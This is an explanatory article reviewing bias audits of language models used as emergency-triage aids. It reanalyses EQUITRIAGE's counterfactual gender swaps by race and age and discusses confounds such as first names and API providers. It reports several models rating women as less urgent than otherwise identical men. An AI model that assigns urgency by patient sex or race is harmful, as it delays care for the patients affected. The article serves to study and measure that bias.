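# Race, gender and age interactions in language-model emergency triage, and what overall fairness figures hide

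## What are triage and undertriage, and how are language models tested for bias in them?

Triage is the sorting of arriving patients by how soon they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this based on the patient's complaint, appearance, history and vital signs. The main US triage scale is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5, the least. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the ESI. Researchers are now testing large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, as triage aids. Some of these tests are bias audits, in which researchers change only the patient's stated sex, race or age and check whether the model assigns a different level.

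### Five levels, one patient with chest pain

When a 58-year-old arrives with chest pain, the nurse works through four questions in order, starting with whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. Chest pain with a systolic blood pressure of 80 and signs that too little blood is reaching the tissues is ESI 1. If the patient is more stable, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk. Active chest pain that might be a heart attack is ESI 2, even if the patient is sitting up and talking.

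Once the nurse has ruled out danger, the choice among the lower three levels depends on how many types of resource (laboratory tests, imaging, intravenous drugs and so on) the patient will probably need. Suppose the pain began after an afternoon of moving furniture and the nurse suspects a strained muscle. If the patient needs an electrocardiogram and blood tests, those are two types of resource, and the level is ESI 3. If the patient needs only the electrocardiogram, the level is ESI 4. A physical examination and a painkiller tablet don't count as resources, so a patient who needs only those is ESI 5. The fourth question is a safety check on the vital signs. If an adult has a pulse above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse reconsiders the level and may make it more urgent.

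Undertriage means assigning a patient less urgency than a stated reference does, and overtriage means assigning more. Undertriage is usually more dangerous. If the 58-year-old is having a heart attack and gets ESI 3, he waits while the damage continues, and the Emergency Nurses Association warns that a missed high-risk patient faces a longer wait and a greater chance of serious harm or death. Overtriage of the furniture-mover takes up some of a clinician's time and a bed, which on a crowded night comes from someone else. But a clinician soon examines an overtriaged patient and tends to catch the mistake, while the 58-year-old is still waiting to be examined.

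Nurses also find this hard. The association puts their accuracy at 59% for assigning ESI levels and about 43% for the high-risk question that separates ESI 2 from the levels below it.

### How far language models have got

At the end of 2026, language models in emergency triage are mostly at the pilot stage. Harden's *AI in Emergency Medicine*, an August 2026 article from the University of Colorado's medical campus, described US emergency departments using AI for dictation, image analysis and monitoring vital signs, generally to support clinicians rather than to make decisions autonomously. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, wrote that evaluations of generative language models on live emergency patients "remain scarce", though their literature search stopped in February 2025.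 *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) has appeared since. It covers a four-week pilot of SHAKED, a general decision aid built on several language models, in the emergency department of a specialist hospital. SHAKED fitted safely into the department's work, but clinicians used it less and less during the pilot.

Adoption has moved faster outside the emergency department. Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage phone line to all eight of its North Carolina sites, according to a December report, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026). People also increasingly ask language models how urgent their symptoms are, according to *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026).

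Language models agreed at best moderately with clinicians in one large recent comparison. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, where physicians rather than nurses do the triage. It compared the models' answers with the ESI levels that 25 emergency physicians had assigned at the time. The main measure was weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises each error by the square of its distance in levels. DeepSeek scored highest, with a kappa of 0.467, and matched the physicians' level exactly in 59.4% of cases. Gemini 2.5 had almost the same kappa, 0.465, but matched exactly in only 43.6%. The fast version of GPT-5 scored lowest, at 0.176. On average, all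 seven models leaned towards overtriage relative to the physicians.

The Thessaloniki study provides limited evidence about bias. The hospital did not record ethnicity, and the models received the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, so the study could not compare racial groups. Its models also date from 2025. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) has since tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but on 50 written cases from a single specialty.

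The best source on agreement with US triage labels is a bias audit, *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026). The five models it tested matched the recorded level exactly in 35% to 44% of cases and came within one level in 83% to 93%, with kappas between 0.44 and 0.60. The trouble was at the most urgent end of the scale, where Gemini-3-Flash assigned ESI 1 to only 1.6% of cases, although 16.8% were recorded as ESI 1, and moved 78% of the true ESI 1 cases down to ESI 2. The recorded share is that high because Young and Matthews balanced their sample across the five levels, so these percentages describe a mix of patients that no real department sees.

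Ashour and El-Banna's (2026) meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* covers AI and machine-learning triage of all kinds. In four studies of adult emergency patients, they found a pooled AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. An AUC is the probability that a system gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to one who did not, so 0.874 means the systems ranked patients well. It does not determine where to draw the line between urgent and not urgent, and Ashour and El-Banna conclude that it does not establish readiness for clinical use. They project 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms.

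### Three meanings of undertriage

Suppose the 58-year-old with chest pain is a woman. The nurse assigned her ESI 3, and so did a model given the same details. Hours later she is in intensive care. When a researcher changes "female" to "male" in the text and resubmits it, the model assigns ESI 2. Did the model undertriage her?

Young and Matthews define their undertriage rate as the share of cases in which the model assigns a less urgent level than the nurse recorded. This rate is easy to compute because every record has a label, but it inherits any errors in the labels. If nurses undertriage women with chest pain, a model that copies the nurses perfectly will show no undertriage of women.

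Undertriage can be judged by what later happened to the patient, such as intensive care, admission or death. These outcomes don't depend on the triage nurse's opinion, which is why Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, set out to compare their system with outcomes as well as with expert consensus. But outcomes can also mislead. The Emergency Nurses Association points out that some patients who were rightly ESI 1 on arrival, for instance with a severe allergic reaction or very low blood sugar, recover and go home the same day. A study that judges triage by admission would count them as overtriaged.

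She was also undertriaged compared with the other version of her case, but in a weaker sense. The model rated her ESI 3 and an otherwise identical man ESI 2, which is more urgent. This shows that the model was inconsistent, but not which rating was right. The inconsistency would count equally if ESI 3 were correct and the man's ESI 2 were an overreaction. Young and Matthews make this point about their own results, which they describe as disagreement rates, not estimates of harm.

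### Building a counterfactual pair

Most audits take their cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public, de-identified database of about 425,000 emergency stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. Each record has the patient's sex, race, complaint, vital signs and ESI level, and linked hospital files add age and what happened afterwards. After Young and Matthews dropped children, obstetric cases and incomplete records, 407,428 stays remained. White patients made up 58.6% of them, Black patients 21.9%, Hispanic patients 7.8% and Asian patients 4.4%. ESI 2 and ESI 3 together accounted for 87% of stays, so in practice most triage decisions are a choice between those two levels.

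The researchers turn each record into a vignette, a short written case. An invented one, following the layout Young and Matthews used, looks like this:

> Patient: Susan, 58-year-old female. Chief complaint: chest pain. Vitals: HR 94, BP 148/88, RR 18, SpO2 97%, temperature 98.4°F. History: hypertension. Medications: lisinopril.

The other version begins "Robert, 58-year-old male" and is otherwise identical, so the two form a counterfactual pair. This approach follows Kusner and colleagues' definition of fairness, under which a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. The first names are made up because the database contains none.

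Now imagine ten such pairs, with these answers from a model:

| Pair | ESI, female version | ESI, male version | Less urgent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | neither |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | female |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | neither |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | female |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | neither |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | male |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | neither |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | female |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | neither |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different levels, here 4 out of 10, or 40%. The F/M ratio divides the number of flips that leave the female version less urgent by the number that leave the male version less urgent, which gives 3 ÷ 1 = 3.0. A ratio of 1.0 would mean that both kinds of flip were equally common. With so few flips, a single pair can change the ratio a lot. If pair 9 had gone the other way, the ratio would have been 1.0.

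The flip rate and the F/M ratio need to be read together. In the audit by Young and Matthews, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a flip rate of 12.0% and an F/M ratio of 2.15. Per thousand pairs, that is 120 flips, about 82 against the woman and 38 against the man. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super had a nearly even ratio of 0.92 but a flip rate of 43.8%, or roughly 210 flips per thousand against the woman and 228 against the man. Both women and men were therefore far more likely to lose urgency to the swap with Nemotron than with DeepSeek. Some flips happen even when the same text goes in twice, at a rate researchers call the noise floor. Audits also report group-level figures, such as the demographic parity difference, which is the gap between women and men in the share assigned ESI 1 or 2, and the calibration gap, which compares their actual admission rates at the same assigned level.

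A flip may be correct, because sex sometimes matters medically. The Emergency Nurses Association lists a possible ectopic pregnancy as an ESI 2 situation, so abdominal pain in a 28-year-old may deserve more urgency if the patient is a woman. Young and Matthews left out cases with an obviously sex-linked complaint but kept general complaints like abdominal pain. Vignettes also omit much of what a nurse uses, such as how the patient looks, breathes and walks.

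### Intersectionality and interaction

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in a 1989 article on US discrimination law. One of her examples was a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and those it hired later lost their jobs when it laid off the newest workers first. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women for years, though those women were white. The court also refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex into a single claim. Crenshaw argued that a law which examines race and sex separately can miss discrimination based on the combination of the two.

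Statisticians have a narrower idea that makes part of this testable. An interaction exists when the effect of one attribute depends on another. Here are invented figures for the share of patients a model assigns to ESI 1 or 2, supposing that the four groups are equally ill:

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| Hispanic patients | 48% | 36% | 12 points |

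If being a woman and being Hispanic each lowered the share by a fixed amount, the share for Hispanic women would be 44%, 4 points below that for Hispanic men. It is actually 36%, 12 points below. The interaction is the difference between these two gaps, 12 − 4 = 8 points.

Belonging to two disadvantaged groups doesn't always compound the disadvantage. According to the Emergency Nurses Association, Vigil and colleagues found in 2015 that Black patients of the US Veterans Administration received less urgent ESI levels than white patients, and that the effect was stronger for Black men than for Black women.

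Whether a study finds an interaction can also depend on whether it compares ratios or counts. Suppose the flip rate is 5% among White patients and 15% among Hispanic patients, with an F/M ratio of 2.0 in both groups. The ratios show no interaction, but the surplus of flips against women is about 17 per thousand pairs among White patients and 50 per thousand among Hispanic patients.

In *AI Triage in Primary Care*, Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) found that analyses of combined attributes, such as age with ethnicity, were "almost absent" from the evidence on triage tools for general practice.

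### Swapping gender within a racial group, and swapping race

Audits that report results by race may have done either of two quite different experiments, and readers easily take one for the other.

Young and Matthews swapped gender and held race fixed. For example, they changed a Hispanic woman's vignette to a Hispanic man's, with a new first name from the same racial group. They then computed the flip rate and F/M ratio separately for each racial group. This tests whether the gap between women and men differs by race, but not whether race itself changes the urgency the model assigns. If a model put every Hispanic patient one level too low, men and women alike, it would produce no flips among Hispanic patients, and the test would miss the error. The vignettes also had no line for race, and the first name was the only field chosen to reflect it.

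Comparing the gender gap between racial groups has a further weakness. The two patients in each pair are identical apart from gender, but the White pairs and the Hispanic pairs come from different people with different complaints. The gender gap varies greatly by complaint (DeepSeek's F/M ratio was 2.15 overall and 9.10 for chest pain), so a racial group with more chest pain in the sample could show a higher ratio for that reason alone. Young and Matthews balanced their sample by complaint and ESI level, but this does not guarantee the same balance within each racial group.

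In the other experiment, the researcher changes only the stated race, which tests whether race affects the triage level. Combining the two swaps gives four versions of every case, one for each cell of a table like the one above. Because the illness is the same in all four, any interaction must come from the labels. Young and Matthews plan to use this combined design in follow-up work. They cite an audit by Lee and colleagues that varied sex and race together, and one by Omar and colleagues that ran 1,000 emergency cases through 32 demographic variations. An audit of this kind is needed to show whether a model rates a Hispanic woman as less urgent than a White man with the same chart.

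## Does the gap between women and men depend on the patient's race?

It may, but the best available data are not enough to tell. In EQUITRIAGE, an audit by Young and Matthews, DeepSeek-V3.1 tended to rate women as less urgent than otherwise identical men in every racial group, with an F/M ratio that ranged from 1.92 for Black patients to 2.79 for Hispanic patients. The disadvantage for women holds up in each group, but the difference between groups is based on few flips, and chance alone would produce a spread that wide about half the time.

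### How the audit worked

Young and Matthews drew 9,368 vignettes from MIMIC-IV-ED, and setting aside 22 with sex-linked complaints left 9,346 pairs. One of their examples is Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing. Her pulse is 78, her breathing rate 46, her blood pressure 211/10 and her pain 8. The other version is DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same numbers. (The lower blood pressure figure is almost certainly a typing error in the hospital record, but both versions contain it.)

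In the standard prompt, Young and Matthews asked each model to act as an experienced triage nurse and give an ESI level with a brief justification. They ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word, so repeated runs should in principle agree. They also tried three other prompts, bringing the total to 374,275 evaluations, but the results by race come from the standard prompt.

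Before running any model, they decided to attribute a flip rate below 5% to random variation. All five models exceeded it:

| Model | Flip rate (95% interval) | F/M ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% (11.4–12.7) | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% (11.1–12.4) | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% (9.3–10.5) | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% (12.1–13.4) | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) |
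| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% (42.8–44.8) | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) |

If an interval for the F/M ratio includes 1.0, the data are compatible with no gap between women and men. By that test, DeepSeek and Gemini leaned against women, Nemotron leaned slightly against men, and the other two models had no clear direction. The evidence for these differences between models is much stronger than the evidence about race that follows. DeepSeek's ratio differed from each of the other four models' ratios (p < 0.00001 for each comparison).

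### The ratios by race

Young and Matthews then sorted the pairs by the race in the hospital record and computed both figures again for each group. Each cell gives the flip rate, then the F/M ratio:

| Patients | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-4.1-Nano | Mistral-Small-3.2 | Nemotron-3-Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.5% / 2.14 | 10.9% / 1.32 | 9.2% / 1.12 | 12.4% / 0.91 | 43.1% / 0.92 |
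| Black | 12.1% / 1.92 | 12.8% / 1.46 | 10.9% / 1.18 | 13.5% / 0.89 | 45.0% / 0.94 |
| Hispanic | 14.5% / 2.79 | 13.3% / 1.40 | 10.3% / 1.11 | 12.4% / 1.24 | 45.3% / 0.95 |
| Asian | 13.6% / 2.47 | 12.3% / 1.14 | 12.1% / 0.77 | 12.1% / 0.84 | 42.8% / 0.85 |
| Other | 11.1% / 2.05 | 12.6% / 1.35 | 10.2% / 1.27 | 14.3% / 0.84 | 43.4% / 0.89 |

Young and Matthews conclude from this table that DeepSeek's bias against women varies by race and is most pronounced for Hispanic and Asian patients. They also point to reversals within particular racial groups, which an aggregate figure would hide. GPT-4.1-Nano leans slightly against women overall but against men among Asian patients (0.77), and Mistral leans slightly against men overall but against women among Hispanic patients (1.24).

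DeepSeek and Gemini, the two models that lean against women, differ in which racial groups have the larger gap. Black patients have the lowest ratio in DeepSeek and the highest in Gemini, while Asian patients have the second highest in DeepSeek and the lowest in Gemini. If both models had learned a common stereotype from similar training text, such as one about Asian women, the orderings would probably be more alike.

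A figure like 2.79 compares Hispanic women with Hispanic men, not with White women, because the audit never changed a patient's race. Since the Hispanic and White pairs come from different patients, even a real difference between 2.79 and 2.14 could have a cause other than race.

### How many flips are behind each ratio

Young and Matthews give intervals for the overall ratios but not for the ratios by race. They also don't report how many pairs each racial group contributed, but their rounded figures limit the possible totals, because flips come in whole numbers and all five models answered the same pairs. For Hispanic patients, the total has to fit five flip rates and five F/M ratios, and between 400 and 1,000 pairs, only totals from 757 to 760 do. The same method gives 381 pairs for Asian patients.

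The Hispanic and Asian totals are 8.1% and 4.1% of the sample, close to those groups' 7.8% and 4.4% shares of all eligible stays. Estimating the White and Black totals from their shares of eligible stays therefore seems reasonable, and gives about 5,480 and 2,050 pairs.

DeepSeek's ratio of 2.79 for Hispanic patients comes from 81 flips against the woman and 29 against the man. If six of the 81 had gone against the man instead, the ratio would have been 75 to 35, or 2.14, the same as for White patients.

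The counts also give a 95% interval for the ratio f/m, where f is the number of flips against the woman and m the number against the man. The logarithm of f/m has a variance of about 1/f + 1/m. For Hispanic patients this is 1/81 + 1/29 = 0.047, so the standard error, its square root, is 0.216. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction on the logarithmic scale, which means dividing and multiplying the ratio of 2.79 by e^0.424, or 1.53. This gives 1.83 to 4.27. The same formula applied to all of DeepSeek's pairs gives 1.90 to 2.44, which matches the interval that Young and Matthews obtained by resampling.

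| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Pairs | Flips against the woman | Flips against the man | F/M ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | about 5,480 | about 429 | about 201 | 2.14 (1.81–2.53) |
| Black | about 2,050 | about 163 | about 85 | 1.92 (1.48–2.50) |
| Hispanic | about 760 | 81 | 29 | 2.79 (1.83–4.27) |
| Asian | 381 | 37 | 15 | 2.47 (1.35–4.49) |

All four intervals lie above 1.0, so DeepSeek's lean against women is not confined to White patients, who dominate the sample.

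The intervals also overlap heavily, but that doesn't rule out a difference, so it's better to compare the groups directly. The Hispanic ratio is 1.31 times the White ratio (95% interval 0.83 to 2.06). A standard test for whether all four ratios could be the same gives a p-value of 0.50 for DeepSeek and between 0.53 and 0.94 for the other four models. These results don't prove that the ratios are equal, because the sample is too small to rule out that DeepSeek's true ratio for Hispanic patients is twice that for White patients.

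The evidence for the local reversals is even weaker. GPT-4.1-Nano's ratio of 0.77 for Asian patients comes from 20 flips against the woman and 26 against the man, so the ratio would have been 1 if three of the 26 had gone the other way. Mistral's ratio of 1.24 for Hispanic patients comes from 52 flips against the woman and 42 against the man, and would have been 1 if five of the 52 had gone the other way.

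The evidence for a racial difference looks somewhat stronger when the gender gap is measured as a difference in flips instead of a ratio. DeepSeek changed its answer in 11.9% of pairs even when Young and Matthews had removed name, gender and age, which left the two versions identical. Random flips like these add to both sides of the F/M ratio and pull it towards 1.0, but they cancel out on average in a subtraction. The surplus of flips against women was 69 per thousand pairs for Hispanic patients, 58 for Asian, 42 for White and 38 for Black patients. The Hispanic surplus exceeds the White one by 27 per thousand, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 55.

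That is close to the usual threshold for significance, but this comparison uses the group with the largest surplus, picked after seeing the results of five models. Tested together, the four DeepSeek surpluses give a p-value of about 0.20. Whether DeepSeek treats Hispanic women worst is a reasonable hypothesis for the next audit to test, but this result is a poor basis for claiming that it does.

The next audit could use the same database to test whether the gap between women and men depends on race. Researchers would need about 8,400 pairs from each of the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between ratios of 2.79 and 2.14. MIMIC-IV-ED has about 31,800 eligible stays by Hispanic patients. Young and Matthews balanced their sample by ESI level and complaint, which suited their main questions but left the smaller racial groups at about their natural share.

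### A first name as the only sign of race

The vignettes don't state race, so a model can infer it only from the first name and any hints in the clinical details. Young and Matthews drew each name from a pool of 20 that matched the patient's recorded race and gender. They list pools only for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, so it is unclear what race a model would infer from the names of patients recorded as "Other".

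Each pool has 20 names, so each Hispanic woman's name appears in about 38 pairs and each Asian woman's name in about 19. One or two names that produce unusual model outputs could therefore shift a subgroup's ratio. Pairs that share a name are also not fully independent, so the true intervals are probably somewhat wider than those above.

A later audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), shows how this can happen. Young and Matthews had four open models rate patients' pain from 0 to 10 and recommend treatment. Some runs stated race and sex outright, and others conveyed them only by name, with two names for each combination of race and sex. In the runs with names, Google's Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men, but almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names.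 Ratings for the other groups averaged 0.13 points above those for Greg Baker and 0.01 above those for Todd Walsh. Young and Matthews did not test this formally and treat it as a hypothesis about their method. If they had used only Greg Baker, though, the difference would have looked like a racial and gender bias.

Names and explicit labels can also lead to different conclusions. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared several ways of signalling a user's group, including dialect and outright statements. An audit that used a single cue would have disagreed with the direction most cues supported in 32.4% of the comparisons for race and 22.6% of those for gender. EQUITRIAGE's only cue for race is a first name without a surname, which is often a weak indicator of a person's race.

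Some evidence suggests that names alone have little effect on triage. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons survived correction for multiple testing, although their method did detect disparities they had planted. If names barely affect a model, any difference in the gender gap when EQUITRIAGE's pairs are sorted by race would have to come mostly from the complaints, ages and vital signs of the patients who happened to be in each group.

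The pain audit comes closer to the design this question needs, because it gave each case all eight combinations of four races and two sexes. In its larger part, Young and Matthews ran 50 clinician-written cases through 17 configurations of 14 models. Across the whole audit, none of the 1,386 comparisons with the White man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On those 50 cases, no group's average pain rating differed from the White man's by more than 0.17 points, and the gap between women and men had no consistent direction. A large interaction between race and sex in how these models rate pain is therefore unlikely. This finding can't be applied to triage, where the model must choose among five levels and a slight change in its assessment can move a patient from ESI 2 to ESI 3. The audit's opioid results were also less precise than its pain ratings.

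### Name or gender?

In EQUITRIAGE's main test, the first name and the word "female" or "male" change together. To separate their effects, Young and Matthews ran three more versions of every case through DeepSeek and Gemini, the two models that tended to disadvantage women. The gender-only version keeps the name, so Keisha becomes a 59-year-old male. The name-only version replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, another name from the pool for Black women. The third version removes the name and gender but keeps the age. They compared the model's answer to each new version with its answer to the original.

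| What changes | DeepSeek: flip rate / F/M ratio | Gemini: flip rate / F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Name and gender (main test) | 12.0% / 2.15 | 11.7% / 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% / 1.57 | 19.2% / 1.00 |
| Name only, same gender | 9.9% / 1.02 | 18.5% / 0.82 |
| Name and gender removed, age kept | 12.9% / 1.25 | 18.0% / 0.95 |

DeepSeek's four flip rates are all close to the rate at which it changes its answer when given identical text, so the ratios are more informative. Changing the gender word alone was enough to put women at a disadvantage, while exchanging one woman's name for another did not shift its answers consistently in either direction. Young and Matthews conclude that the bias comes from the gender word.

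Swapping only the gender word produced a surplus of about 24 flips per thousand against women, compared with 44 when the name changed too. The gender word therefore accounts for a little over half of the gap, and the rest appears only when a woman's name also becomes a man's.

Changing only the gender word did not consistently shift Gemini's results in favor of women or men. The results leaned against women only when the name and gender word changed together. Young and Matthews interpret this as an interaction, in which Gemini reacts to a gendered name combined with a matching gender word but not to either alone.

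The experiment can't exclude the simpler possibility that Gemini infers gender from the first name and mostly ignores the gender word after it. If so, the gender-only swap would have no direction and the combined swap would, without any interaction. Nobody tested changing a woman's name to a man's while keeping the gender word the same. The name-only version exchanged names of the same gender, so it tests whether Gemini's answers depend on which woman's name appears, not whether they depend on the name being a woman's. The effect of that untested swap could also account for the missing half of DeepSeek's gap.

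This matters for the racial comparison because the name would then signal both gender and race. A model might infer gender less reliably from some of the Asian names in the pool than from "Susan" or "Robert". Gemini's low ratio for Asian patients, 1.14, could therefore reflect the choice of names rather than a difference in how it treats patients it identifies as Asian women. This is speculation, but it can't be ruled out with a pool of only 20 names.

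Without name and gender, the woman's and the man's texts are the same, so there is no gap between them to measure. DeepSeek's ratio of 1.25 for this version can only compare the labelled originals with their unlabelled versions. Young and Matthews interpret the ratio as bias that remains after blinding and attribute it to age, but the result is harder to interpret than they suggest.

### Did a change of provider inflate Gemini's flip rates?

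Oddly, Gemini changed fewer of its answers in this experiment when both name and gender changed (11.7%) than when only the name changed, from one woman's name to another (18.5%). Young and Matthews suggest that answers are more stable when the name and gender word match, because they reinforce each other. This might explain the 19.2% flip rate for "Keisha, 59-year-old male", where they don't match, but not the 18.5% for "Aaliyah, 59-year-old female", where they match as well as they do in the original.

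A more mundane explanation is that the two halves of each comparison came from different services. Young and Matthews ran Gemini's main test through a hosted service called Ollama Cloud, then ran the three additional versions through another, OpenRouter, and compared the two sets of answers. A case could therefore count as a flip just because the two services would have answered the same text differently. DeepSeek ran on Ollama Cloud throughout, and its rates show no comparable jump, although its noise makes it a poor control.

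The audit's noise measurement doesn't resolve this. Young and Matthews submitted 500 vignettes to Gemini twice and found that the answer changed in 2 of 499 valid cases, or 0.4%. Both submissions went through OpenRouter, though, so the test shows only that answers are consistent within that service. Young and Matthews acknowledge that the two services may not be comparable, but still attribute the higher flip rates to the changed text.

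If changing one element really causes no more flips than changing both, the services would have to disagree on at least about 8% of identical cases to explain the results. If the name-only swap has no effect at all, they would have to disagree on 18.5%. The three flip rates all fall between 18.0% and 19.2% even though the changes to the text were very different, which also suggests a common cause.

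Disagreement on this scale is plausible for some models. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested the same open models at temperature 0 on the same hardware, changing only the software that runs them. In one example, 27% of a small DeepSeek model's answers to a set of maths problems changed. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) found that changing the software moved a small Llama model's benchmark scores by up to 5.5 points out of 100 on average, but a small Gemma model's by no more than 1. The effects were weaker on tests of social bias than on factual questions.

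In the pain audit, Young and Matthews ran a compressed copy of Gemma 3 on their own workstation and a more precise copy hosted by a commercial service. The hosted copy recommended the high opioid dose 23 to 25 percentage points more often, but its pain ratings were nearly the same, and the differences between patient groups did not change detectably.

None of these studies tested Gemini. Google does not release Gemini's weights, so both services presumably passed the requests on to Google. A difference would then have to come from the services' settings, such as how much hidden reasoning they allow, or from an update to the model between the two runs. Failed requests are an unlikely cause, because Gemini's gender-only run needed one retry and the run without name and gender needed 13,035, yet their flip rates are almost the same.

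The provider change probably explains much of the excess in the flip rates, but it does less to explain why the surplus of flips against women disappeared in the gender-only swap. Random disagreement between services would add flips in both directions and leave most of that surplus in place. The surplus was about 17 per thousand pairs in the main test and approximately zero, plus or minus about 9 per thousand, in the gender-only swap. Its disappearance may therefore be real, and the effect of gendered names is still the simplest explanation. Gemini's main ratio of 1.34 and its ratios by race are unaffected, because both versions of those pairs went through Ollama Cloud.

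Two inexpensive runs would resolve most of the uncertainty. Sending the 9,346 original vignettes through OpenRouter would show how often the services give different answers for identical text. Changing the name Keisha to DeShawn but keeping the word "female" would show whether Gemini infers the patient's gender from the name.

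## Does the gap between women and men depend on age?

The gap depends on age in at least two models, and the evidence is much stronger than it is for race. But two audits from 2026 differ on which women are disadvantaged. In EQUITRIAGE, which swapped gender in 9,346 Boston emergency cases, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1-Nano were most biased against women at ages 65 and over. In a smaller study of a single headache case, three other models sent young women to the emergency room less often than young men, and the difference was gone by 65. Both results can be right, because the age at which women are rated less urgent than men probably depends on the complaint.

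### A gap that grows with age in two models

Young and Matthews sorted their pairs into three age bands. The table gives the F/M ratio for each band, then the flip rate:

| Model | F/M, 18–44 | F/M, 45–64 | F/M, 65 and over | Flips, 18–44 | Flips, 45–64 | Flips, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.91 | 1.66 | 2.13 | 13.4% | 10.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.68 | 9.6% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
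| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.87 | 2.90 | 1.97 | 13.5% | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 14.5% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 44.8% | 42.9% | 43.3% |

Young and Matthews don't give the number of pairs in each age band, but the three flip rates, weighted by band size, must average to each model's overall rate. A split of about 40%, 28% and 32%, or roughly 3,700, 2,600 and 3,000 pairs, satisfies this for all five models. With these counts, Gemini's ratio has a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.08 in the youngest band and 1.69 to 2.69 in the oldest. For GPT-4.1-Nano, the intervals are 0.65 to 0.99 and 1.32 to 2.14. For either model, chance would produce differences this large between the bands in fewer than one in ten thousand samples, so the result holds after any reasonable correction for the number of models and subgroups that Young and Matthews examined.

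DeepSeek disadvantages women in every age band, most of all between 45 and 64. Young and Matthews count it among the models whose gap grows with age, but after 65 its ratio falls nearly to its level in the youngest band. The middle-age peak is also less certain, with a p-value of about 0.02, close to the 0.03 or so for Nemotron's three ratios, which Young and Matthews treat as showing no meaningful gradient.

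The age bands contain different patients, so something other than age could explain the gradient. Severity is an unlikely explanation. Gemini's ratio by severity was highest, at 2.03, for patients recorded as ESI 1, and the sickest patients tend to be older, but ESI 1 cases make up only 16.8% of the sample, too few to raise the ratio for everyone over 65 to 2.13. The mix of complaints is a more plausible explanation, because Gemini and DeepSeek both disadvantage women most on chest pain, and Young and Matthews don't report how many of the chest pain patients were young.

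Part of the gradient could reflect sound clinical judgment. A model that accounted for possible pregnancy in women with abdominal pain would rate some young women as more urgent than the matching men, which would lower the ratio in the youngest band only. Gemini's ratio for abdominal pain is 1.76 across all ages, so it doesn't rate women with that complaint as more urgent overall, but it might still do so for young women.

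Young and Matthews suggest a different explanation, that models attribute acute symptoms in older women to harmless causes such as muscle pain or anxiety. They did not test this, but the standard prompt asked for a brief justification with every answer, so someone could count how often those causes appear for women and men of each age.

They also attribute part of DeepSeek's bias to age, because its ratio was 1.25 with name and gender removed and 1.00 with age removed too. But only the 1.25 involves the labelled originals, while the 1.00 comes from comparing two identical texts, which should give a ratio of about 1.0 however much a model relies on age.

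### One headache, 630 answers

The opposite age pattern comes from Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*. Wong wrote one message, in which a patient describes two weeks of headache that painkillers don't relieve, blurring vision, nausea most mornings and sometimes seeing spots. A final sentence gave the patient's age and, in six of the seven versions, gender. Wong sent each version 30 times to each of three models, choosing cheaper and faster ones because companies are likeliest to build symptom checkers on them. The models had to name a diagnosis, rate the severity from 1 to 10, and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. This is how many of the 30 runs ended in the emergency room:

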